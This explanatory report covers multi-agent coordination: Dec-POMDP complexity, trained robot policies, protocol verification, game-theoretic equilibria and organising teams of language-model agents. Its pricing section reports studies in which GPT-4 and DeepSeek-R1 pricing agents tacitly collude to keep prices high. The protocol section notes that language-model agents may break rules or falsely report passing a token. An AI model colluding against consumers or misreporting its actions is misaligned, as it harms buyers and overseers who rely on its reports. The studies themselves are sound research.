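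### A model of two robots and one bay

Suppose the two robots, X and Y, share a loading bay and have no radio link. At each step, each robot either enters the bay or waits. Its sensor then shows the bay as clear or busy, and is sometimes wrong. The firm gains 5 if exactly one robot enters, loses 10 if both enter and collide, and gains nothing if both wait.

The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) define it for two agents in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Its main parts are:

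- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A_i, the set of actions open to agent i.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R, the reward, which is a single number for the whole group.
- Ω_i, the set of observations agent i can make.
- O, the probability of each pair of observations, given the actions and the resulting state.
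- h, the horizon, or number of steps.

Each agent has its own policy π_i, a complete plan that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might make. It can't use the other agent's observations. The designer looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward:

V(π₁, π₂) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_h]

Here R_t is the group's reward at step t. Since the agents share this reward, neither can gain at the other's expense.

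### Counting the plans

At the first step, a robot has seen nothing, so its plan needs one entry. At the second step, the robot has seen either "clear" or "busy", so the plan needs two entries, and at the third step it needs four. A three-step plan therefore has seven entries. Each entry is "go" or "wait", so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans.

| Steps | Entries in a plan | Plans for each robot | Pairs of plans |
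|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 billion billion |

Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, give the general formula for the number of plans per agent:

|A_i|^((|Ω_i|^h − 1) / (|Ω_i| − 1))

The horizon h is in an exponent that is itself in an exponent, which is why one more step does so much damage.

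Predicting what one pair of plans will do is much easier. Over four steps, there are only 85 combinations of what the two robots may have seen by the time they act, so a program can follow them all and calculate the expected reward. It could do this for a billion pairs, but not for 4.6 billion billion. The designer also can't shorten the search by working out the best plan for one robot first, because whether X should go in after seeing "clear" depends on what Y would do after each thing Y might have seen.

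### Why no general method can be fast

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can solve every case efficiently, even one that avoids going through all the pairs. They showed that, even for two agents, deciding whether a joint plan can earn at least a given reward is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess correctly. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it.

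The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square grid so that neighbouring tiles match. The puzzle is hard partly because a short description can define a huge grid. For example, 20 binary digits are enough to specify a width of a million squares. The proof turns this puzzle into a task for two agents, who are each shown one randomly chosen square. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the group loses points if the two answers couldn't both belong to one valid tiling. The agents can't talk, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both plans follow the same valid tiling. Anyone who could find such plans quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

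Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law is NP-complete. A fast method could still exist, because nobody has proved that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. The two robots' problem, however, cannot be solved in polynomial time. A method that did so would solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time, and mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different classes. The stronger claim that the worst cases take more than exponential time rests on an unproved assumption.

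### What shared observations change

The result holds even if the two agents' observations together reveal the exact state of the world. The problem is then hard only because neither agent knows what the other has seen.

If both robots see the full state, the designer can treat them as one decision-maker that chooses a pair of actions. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best pair for each state at each step. With 100 states, four steps and four pairs of actions, that takes 1,600 evaluations. Each robot then gets its half of the solution and can predict what the other will do, because both see the same state.

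*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) shows how the problem's difficulty depends on what the agents can observe and whether they can exchange messages without penalty.

| What the agents can see | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
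| Even together, they remain uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, though the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time. If messages carry a penalty, the two NEXP-complete entries don't change. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) likewise found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that communication didn't lower the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they considered.

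Planning is therefore easier under central control, where a control room collects every observation and directs both robots, than under central design alone, where the firm writes the robots' plans and then leaves the robots to carry them out. But even a polynomial method can be impractical, because the number of states grows with the number of robots. If each of twelve robots can be in any of 100 places, there are 10²⁴ possible arrangements.

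### Getting by without the best plan

The proof concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Oliehoek's group solved some of them exactly over much longer horizons than the worst case suggests, by merging observation histories that require the same decision. Approximate methods can handle hundreds of agents, but finding a plan guaranteed to be within a fixed distance of the best is also NEXP-complete. A firm that uses a fast approximation usually can't tell how far its plan is from the best one.

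The designer can sometimes calculate an upper limit on how well any plan could do. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) does this by calculating how well the agents could do if the true state were periodically revealed to them. Extra information can't make the best plan worse, so no plan without it can do better. If the limit is 100 and the designer's plan earns 90, the best plan would earn at most 10 more.

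Planning is also easier when the robots are identical. If only the number of robots following each plan matters, the designer can count robots instead of tracking them individually. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) proves that the work then grows only polynomially with the number of agents, provided that the horizon and the sets of actions and observations stay fixed. For example, there are about 69 billion ways to assign eight two-step plans to twelve individual robots, but only 50,388 ways to decide how many robots follow each plan. The number of plans per robot still grows very quickly as the horizon gets longer.

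### Training together, acting apart

Designers of larger systems often train the agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error according to the rewards it earns. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents usually train in a simulator. The training program has access to every agent's observations and actions, the common reward and sometimes the true state. After training, each agent follows a policy that uses only its own observations.

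In one family of methods, a "critic" learns to judge the agents' joint actions and uses its verdicts to improve each agent's policy. The designer discards the critic before the agents start work. In another, the training program breaks the group's value down into one value per agent. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest version, a sum:

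Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Q is the expected reward for the joint action a after the joint history h, and each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. This can go wrong at the loading bay, where the true reward is −10 if both robots go, 5 if only one goes and 0 if both wait. If training tries all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum gives each robot −2.5 for going and 2.5 for waiting, so both wait and nothing gets loaded.

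Going is better than waiting if the other robot waits and worse if it goes, which a sum can't express. According to Amato, QMIX, a popular refinement, should also struggle when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Later methods can represent more of these cases. The firm could also simply give X priority.

Most policies learned by a central controller can't be split into exactly equivalent policies for separate agents, because the controller can base one agent's action on another's observations. For example, it can tell X to go in because Y's sensor shows "clear", but X can't apply that rule without seeing Y's sensor.

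The policies that agents keep are fitted to the simulator and to one another. Suppose loading always takes one step in the simulator, and the robots learn that X goes first and Y follows at the next step. The bay is always clear by then, so Y never needs its sensor and may learn to ignore it. In the real depot, a heavy parcel keeps X in the bay for two steps, and Y drives into X. The training program could have detected the problem, but it is no longer involved. The firm could vary the loading times in the simulator, but this protects only against changes the firm thinks of. Replacing X with a newer robot could cause the same trouble, much as Hanabi players trained in separate pairs may misread each other's hints.

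The approach is still the usual one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for cooperative agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) says much the same about research and applications, but notes that training depends on central infrastructure. *ACPO* (2026) treats it as standard because central control at run time doesn't suit many real systems, such as power grids and traffic signals.

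In a revision from September 2026, Amato calls these methods by far the most popular but adds that they don't always perform best. Under mild assumptions, methods with a central critic are theoretically equivalent to those in which each agent learns with its own critic. In experiments, they often perform similarly and sometimes worse. A critic based on the true state, which the agents can't see, can be misleading.

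Researchers also look for faults after training. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests both agents that share one neural network and agents that each learn separately. Sharing makes better use of training data, while separate networks can specialise but usually need more training. Any fault in a shared network is present in every agent that uses it. In either case, the designer chooses the reward and the training procedure but doesn't write the rules that the agents follow, and can't find them just by inspecting the network.

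### What flexibility costs

A designer who writes every rule may still be surprised by what the agents do together. Jennings gives two reasons. First, autonomous agents decide while they are running whether to interact, with whom and when. Their decisions depend on their internal state, what they perceive and their place in the organisation. An agent that receives a request may accept it, refuse it or negotiate a change, so the sender can't know the outcome in advance. Second, interactions can produce group behaviour that no one could work out by studying each agent separately.

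Both reasons apply even when the agents share a designer and have no selfish goals. They apply, for example, to twelve robots from one firm that may refuse one another's requests. But Jennings's word "inherently" needs some qualification, because a firm with an accurate model of the depot and fixed policies for its robots can simulate them and estimate how often each outcome will occur. In practice, the firm rarely knows every situation the robots will meet, and flexible agents are most useful in the situations it did not anticipate.

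Jennings describes three ways to make a system more predictable: using protocols whose properties designers can analyse formally, fixing the organisation in advance, or limiting how agents may interact. Each takes away some of the flexibility that made agents attractive. With a fixed loading rota, the depot manager would know who will be in the bay at ten o'clock. But if the ten o'clock van had a puncture, the bay would stand empty, whereas couriers who could negotiate would swap slots.

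A rigid plan can also be less predictable than it looks. In Jennings's factory example, the standard approach is a central schedule that covers the whole plant for about a day. Machines break down and operations take longer than expected, so the factory rarely keeps to the schedule. The controller must then put considerable effort into drawing up a new one or use the old one as a rough guide. In the alternative approach, each part and each machine has an agent, and the agents negotiate as the work proceeds. Jennings reports higher throughput and greater robustness from such systems, but acknowledges that no standard measurements showed agent-based software to be better in general.

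### What a proof about a protocol covers

A designer who fixes the protocol can use formal verification to check it. A program called a model checker can go through every situation that the protocol's rules allow, rather than only a sample.

Suppose the two robots now have a radio link and share a digital token. A robot may enter the bay only while it holds the token, and it passes the token to the other robot as it leaves. Each robot is away, waiting or loading, and one of them holds the token, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. If both robots start away from the bay, they can reach only 12 of these under the rules, and none of the 12 has both robots loading. The robots therefore can't collide in the bay, regardless of the order of events or how long they run.

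The same check shows that if X holds the token but has nothing more to load, Y waits forever. The designer can add a rule that an idle robot gives up the token on request, then run the check again. Twelve robots would have about 6.4 million combinations, which a computer can still search, but each detail added to the model multiplies that number.

The proof applies to the model, so it protects the depot only if the real robots behave as the model assumes. With ordinary programs, engineers can often establish this from the code. With language-model agents, several of the assumptions fail:

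- **The agent takes only the steps the rules allow.** A language model may enter without the token or report that it has passed it on when it hasn't. Phi-3 sometimes broke even the naming game's simple rule for accepting names.
- **Each message has one meaning.** Two agents can read "finished by six" differently.
- **The list of states is complete.** A language model's next action can depend on everything in its context, including text from outsiders, so a checker can't list all the possibilities.
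- **The program stays the same.** A provider may update the model, and even a small change to a prompt can matter, as Bin Tareaf's tests showed.

Small error rates add up. Suppose each of twelve robots enters the bay ten times a day and follows the token rule 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of a day without a violation is then 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

The firm can recover part of the guarantee by enforcing the rule outside the language models. An ordinary program could hold the token and open the bay door only for the robot whose turn it is. A proof about that program would rule out two robots in the bay at once, whatever the models write, as long as the door works. The proof wouldn't ensure that loading continues, because a robot might never leave. If the program lets in the next robot after ten minutes, the risk of a collision returns, so the program needs a reliable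 sensor to show that the bay is empty.

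## What can be predicted when agents pursue their own goals?

If the two robots at the loading bay belong to rival firms, neither firm can read or rewrite the other's program. Someone who knows what each firm wants may still be able to predict what the robots will do. Game theorists assume that each agent does whatever best serves its own goal, given what the others do, and look for combinations of behaviour in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

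### When no agent gains by changing alone

Such a combination is called a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who introduced the idea in 1950. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) defines it as a collection of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by switching alone. Let s_i be agent i's strategy, s_−i the strategies of all the others, and u_i agent i's payoff. Then for every agent i and every alternative strategy t,

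u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(t, s_−i)

Suppose a robot that loads alone earns its owner 5, a robot that waits earns nothing, and a collision costs each owner 10. X's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Y enters | Y waits |
|---|---|---|
| X enters | −10, −10 | 5, 0 |
| X waits | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

X entering while Y waits is an equilibrium, because X would lose 5 by waiting and Y would cause a collision by entering. The reverse is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each robot enters with probability 1/3. Entering then earns 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 10 = 0 on average, the same as waiting, so neither robot can gain by changing its probability. In this equilibrium, the robots collide one time in nine.

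Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may randomise their choices. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), this guarantee let economists design markets and institutions knowing that an equilibrium would exist. Nash's result doesn't ensure that the equilibrium is good for anyone.

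### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case of a bad equilibrium in 1920. In the modern version, many drivers travel between two towns, and no single driver noticeably affects the traffic. They choose between a wide road that always takes 1 hour and a narrow road that takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so every driver takes it, and the trip takes 1 hour. A controller who could assign drivers to roads would instead minimise the average time,

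x · x + (1 − x) · 1

which is lowest when x = 1/2. Half the drivers then need 1 hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. Selfish drivers won't keep to this assignment, because anyone on the wide road could save half an hour by switching. A driver who switches saves time but slows down everyone already on the narrow road.

The price of anarchy measures this loss. It is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total travel time that any assignment could achieve, which here is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that the ratio is at most 4/3 in every road network with linear delays, where each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. A planner can use this limit without knowing the road layout or who is travelling where.

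The limit doesn't hold for roads that clog more suddenly. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers would still need 1 hour. The best assignment would put about 79% of them on the narrow road and cut the average to 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.5. The price of anarchy grows without bound as the exponent rises. For these cases, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total time selfish drivers spend is at most the total that twice as many drivers would spend under the best assignment.

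### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every trip longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a bridge that takes T/100 minutes to cross when T drivers use it, then follows a road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with a 45-minute road and ends with a second bridge like the first. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

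The city then opens a link, so short that it takes no time to cross, from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a bridge takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for the road, so each driver's fastest route uses both bridges, whatever the others do. Every trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

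A controller could lower the average travel time by sending 500 drivers across the link and dividing the rest equally between the old routes. Each bridge would then take 22.5 minutes to cross. The 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, for an average of 64.7, slightly better than before the link opened. But each of the 3,500 could save time by joining the 500, so this division wouldn't last without control. The price of anarchy is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24, which is within Roughgarden and Tardos's limit.

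### When an equilibrium predicts little

Each of Braess's drivers has one best choice, so the outcome is predictable. The loading bay has three equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one will occur. In an example from Quanta Magazine, two friends prefer different restaurants but above all want to eat together, so meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. Which one they choose depends on habits or hints that aren't in the payoffs. Similarly, the language models in Flint Ashery's populations settled on a letter that earned no more than the others.

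A prediction also fails if the observer is wrong about what the agents want. Suppose Y's owner faces a penalty for late delivery, so that loading is worth 20 to Y instead of 5. X knows this, but the observer doesn't. In the equilibrium with random choices, Y still enters with probability 1/3, but X now enters with probability 2/3, because X's probability of entering must make entering and waiting equally good for Y. The robots collide in two attempts out of nine, twice as often as the observer expects. Mechanism design can give agents a reason to reveal how much an outcome is worth to them, but only if someone can set the rules.

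Even agents that know the payoffs may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose a courier parks illegally in one of two streets each day, and a traffic warden checks one of them. The courier picks the street the warden didn't check the day before, and the warden picks the street where the courier last parked.

| Day | Courier | Warden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High Street | High Street | Fine |
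| 2 | Mill Street | High Street | No fine |
| 3 | Mill Street | Mill Street | Fine |
| 4 | High Street | Mill Street | No fine |
| 5 | High Street | High Street | Fine |

Day 5 repeats day 1, so the cycle never ends. In the only equilibrium, both choose each street with equal probability. The cycle matches this on average, since the courier uses each street half the time and gets a fine every other day. But an observer who relied on the equilibrium would put the chance of a fine at one half each day, while anyone who knew the two rules could predict each day exactly.

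Economists have long hoped that players with enough experience would reach an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues report that after seven decades, nobody knows a learning rule that does this in every game from every starting point and whose steps are quick to compute. They show that almost all two-player games have rules that always reach an equilibrium. One such rule moves the players in a straight line towards an equilibrium, but calculating the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium.

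Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved a related limit in 2016 for players who each know only their own payoffs. According to Quanta Magazine, no method of adapting to earlier rounds efficiently leads such players to even an approximate equilibrium in every game. The limit comes from how much information the players would have to exchange, so faster computers or better algorithms wouldn't remove it.

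### Is it still hard to compute an equilibrium?

An observer who knows every payoff could try to calculate an equilibrium directly. Computer scientists proved in the 2000s that this problem is PPAD-complete, even for two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for the same reason that a line of points with a start must also have an end. It is easy to look up the next point from each one, but if each point has a label of 40 binary digits, the line can contain about a trillion points. A fast method for finding equilibria would also find the end of any such line quickly.

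Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. One exists if P equals NP, and whether it does is the biggest open problem in mathematics, according to the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). But the planning problem that Bernstein and colleagues studied is hard whether or not P equals NP.

Assumptions about difficulty can also turn out to be false. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms for 3-SAT that refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long that problem takes to solve. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this doesn't directly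 contradict the corresponding assumption for PPAD, which already allows for savings as large as the new algorithms achieve.

Cryptography also provides evidence that equilibria are hard to find. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list several results that derive the difficulty of PPAD from problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, so a fast method for finding equilibria would show that these beliefs are wrong. Their own result covers games in which each player wants to choose a higher number when the others do, as sellers often do with prices. Such games always have an equilibrium without random choices, but finding one is probably hard too when there are many players.

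An approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by switching strategies, would often be enough. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for two players that finds strategies from which neither could gain more than about 0.31. This was a real advance on the earlier limit of 1/3, but a player who could gain 0.31 still has a strong reason to switch. Deng and colleagues prove that, if the PPAD assumption holds, then for any allowed gain below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method can always find such an approximate equilibrium.

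It is therefore reasonable to call the general problem hard, under assumptions that have not been refuted as of 2026. Many particular games are easier to solve. Standard optimisation software can find the equilibrium of a road network like Braess's, and a few lines of algebra give the competitive price for two similar sellers.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Although that price is easy to calculate, it may not be what the sellers charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version, two programs set their prices at the same time in each period. They couldn't exchange messages and started with no knowledge of the market. They learned by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each price is in each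 situation:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation (the recent prices), a is the price the program chose, π is the resulting profit, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is the value of the best price a′ in s′. α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest value in its table and occasionally tries a random one.

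In the market's standard settings, each unit costs the seller 1. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium if the sellers meet only once, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92. In experiments of 1,000 sessions each, the programs typically ended up charging somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive price.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier study in which programs with no memory of past actions also kept prices high, although a seller with no memory can't punish a rival for undercutting. They therefore examined the strategies their own programs had learned. If one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Economists expect a cartel to discipline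 its members in this way, but the programs had no agreement.

However, the learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change a day, 300,000 periods would take more than 800 years. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the time scale as an open issue. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) made it their main objection in *Artificial Collusion*. The version that *Management Science* published in June 2026 concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to the firm's goals. For example, a firm that values each period's profit at 95% of the previous period's gives profit 300 periods away less than a millionth of the weight of profit today.

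Abada and Lambin (2023) studied programs that operate batteries. They argue that outcomes that look collusive may arise because the programs explored too few alternatives, rather than from sophisticated strategy.

Language models avoid slow learning because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was a program.

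The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. In the first, they repeated that profit was the main goal. In the second, they noted that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to considerably higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A price above the monopoly level reduces the sellers' joint profit, so at least some of the excess was a mistake rather than successful collusion.

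To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. This shows that such plans affect prices, but the increase is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. On their own, the agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of 88,419 sentences. The main result held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

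### Did theory foretell the collusion?

Economists knew long before these experiments that rivals could keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose each delivery costs two rival courier firms 1, and each firm sells 10 − 2p + r deliveries a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set prices only once, the equilibrium price is 4. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged 5.50.

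| | Rival charges 5.50 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 5.50 | 20.25 | 13.50 |
| Firm charges 4 | 22.50 | 18.00 |

The table shows the firm's daily profit. Suppose each firm charges 5.50 until the other undercuts it, and 4 ever after. A firm that undercuts gains 2.25 on the first day and loses 2.25 on every later day. If it values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, undercutting doesn't pay when

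2.25 ≤ 2.25 × δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. Sufficiently patient firms can therefore keep the price at 5.50. But it is also an equilibrium for both always to charge 4, however patient they are. The folk theorem extends this to repeated games in general: if players are patient enough, a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

So theory showed that collusion was possible, but did not predict that it would happen. The closest thing to a prediction that Calvano and colleagues mention is a 2015 paper in which Bruno Salcedo argued that optimised pricing algorithms would inevitably collude. But his argument assumed that each algorithm could read the others from time to time while they stayed unchanged. Calvano and colleagues considered analytical results out of reach for programs that learn by trial and error, so they ran experiments.

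Theory has done better at predicting what weakens collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives two predictions from a model much like the courier example. Sellers should find it harder to keep prices high if one of them is less patient, since that seller gains more from undercutting. It should also be harder if one has less market data, since that seller can't reliably tell when the other has undercut it. The paper tests both predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, setting each agent's patience through its instructions, and also tries several other combinations of sellers.

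| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Both predictions got the direction of the effect right but not its size, because in the simple model a seller that cared only about the current period would always undercut, and the price would fall all the way to the competitive level. The jump to 36% with three sellers is also hard to reconcile with the standard view that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, although the results for four and five sellers fit it. The theory made no clear prediction about mixing models of different sizes, where the larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow.

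### Simulating the group

These experiments are themselves simulations, and researchers can use them to learn things they can't learn from an equilibrium, such as how long prices take to rise or which of several equilibria the sellers reach. Unlike a real market, a simulation can also be rerun from any point with one detail changed, as Fish and colleagues did with the agents' plans.

The number of runs limits what a simulation can show about rare events. If none of 21 runs ends in a price war, the true rate could still be as high as 13%, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without one, that limit is 0.3%. But more runs don't help if the simulated agents or their market differ from the real ones.

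Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and self-learning pricing programs in the same simulated market and varied how many of the sellers were programs. With two sellers, prices tended to rise, and never fell, as programs replaced people. With three, the programs weakened competition only if most sellers used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. A simulation with programs alone would therefore be a poor guide to a market where experienced people still set some of the prices.

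There is less evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Keppo and colleagues, studied pricing algorithms at German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which a language model and a Q-learning program failed to keep prices high together. But the petrol station results were already public, so they don't test a prediction made in advance. Firms also rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it's hard to tell whether the stations' programs had learned to collude or raised prices for some other reason.

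Simulations in which language models stand in for people need separate checking. Bin Tareaf's small models, for example, didn't switch conventions at the same thresholds as people. If the real agents will also be language models, the simulation can use the same models, which removes this source of error. Whoever runs the simulation would still have to guess a rival firm's private instructions, and in Fish and colleagues' experiments, a few sentences in such instructions changed the price substantially.

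## Which form of coordination works better for language-model agents?

The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested worked for rival sellers, but most teams of language-model agents work for one user on one job, such as writing a market report or a piece of software. Their developer can appoint an orchestrator to split up the job and check the parts, or let the agents divide the work among themselves as peers. Experiments so far don't favour either form in general. The results depend heavily on whether the job divides into parts that agents can do separately. If it doesn't, a single agent often performs better than any team.

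### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents each work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks, reviews the results and combines them. The sub-agents don't exchange messages with one another.
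- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another for several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested these arrangements on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of arrangement, benchmark and model. All arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to split the budget that a single agent could use alone.

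The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks, and the relative change for three kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

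The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. The largest loss was in Minecraft planning, where the rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative decrease of 70.0%. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 2% and centralised teams lost 19%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

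Individual runs show why the two extremes differ so much. When a team judges a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do all this in sequence and runs out of budget before it has covered everything. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget.

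Centralised and decentralised teams performed about equally well. The decentralised teams did better on three of the five benchmarks in the table and worse on two. Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for centralised teams and 46.6% for single agents. Hybrid teams averaged 45.2% and took 44 turns per task, compared with 26 to 28 for centralised and decentralised teams and 7 for a single agent. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there may be due to chance.

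In a further test on web research, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents, for all three companies' models. This suggests that, at least for web research, a developer who can afford only a few strong models may do better to use them as sub-agents.

### Do teams make 17 times as many errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because the paper uses two measures of error. One divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's. Based on the average success rates, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.18. This ratio could never reach 17, because even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often as the single agent.

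The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The researchers derived it from the text that agents produced during a task, with a single agent counting as 1. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The measure is hard to interpret for independent agents, because they never communicate and have no coordination failures in the paper's breakdown of errors. Once the researchers accounted for a team's other features, the measure did not significantly help to predict the team's success.

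The breakdown of errors is better evidence that checking helps. Single agents overlooked something established earlier in the task at rates of 16% to 25%, depending on the benchmark or model. The rate was 24% for independent agents, 11% for agents that debated with one another and 8% for teams with an orchestrator. Agents that check each other's work therefore seem to catch much of what an orchestrator would.

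### Picking the right team without predicting its score

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success rates from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of how a team communicates. On combinations left out of the fitting, it identified the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the formula explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373).

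These two results are compatible, because choosing the better arrangement requires only ranking the arrangements correctly. Suppose the formula predicts a success rate of 50% for a centralised team and 40% for a single agent, and the true rates are 80% and 65%. Both predictions are far too low, but they correctly rank the centralised team first.

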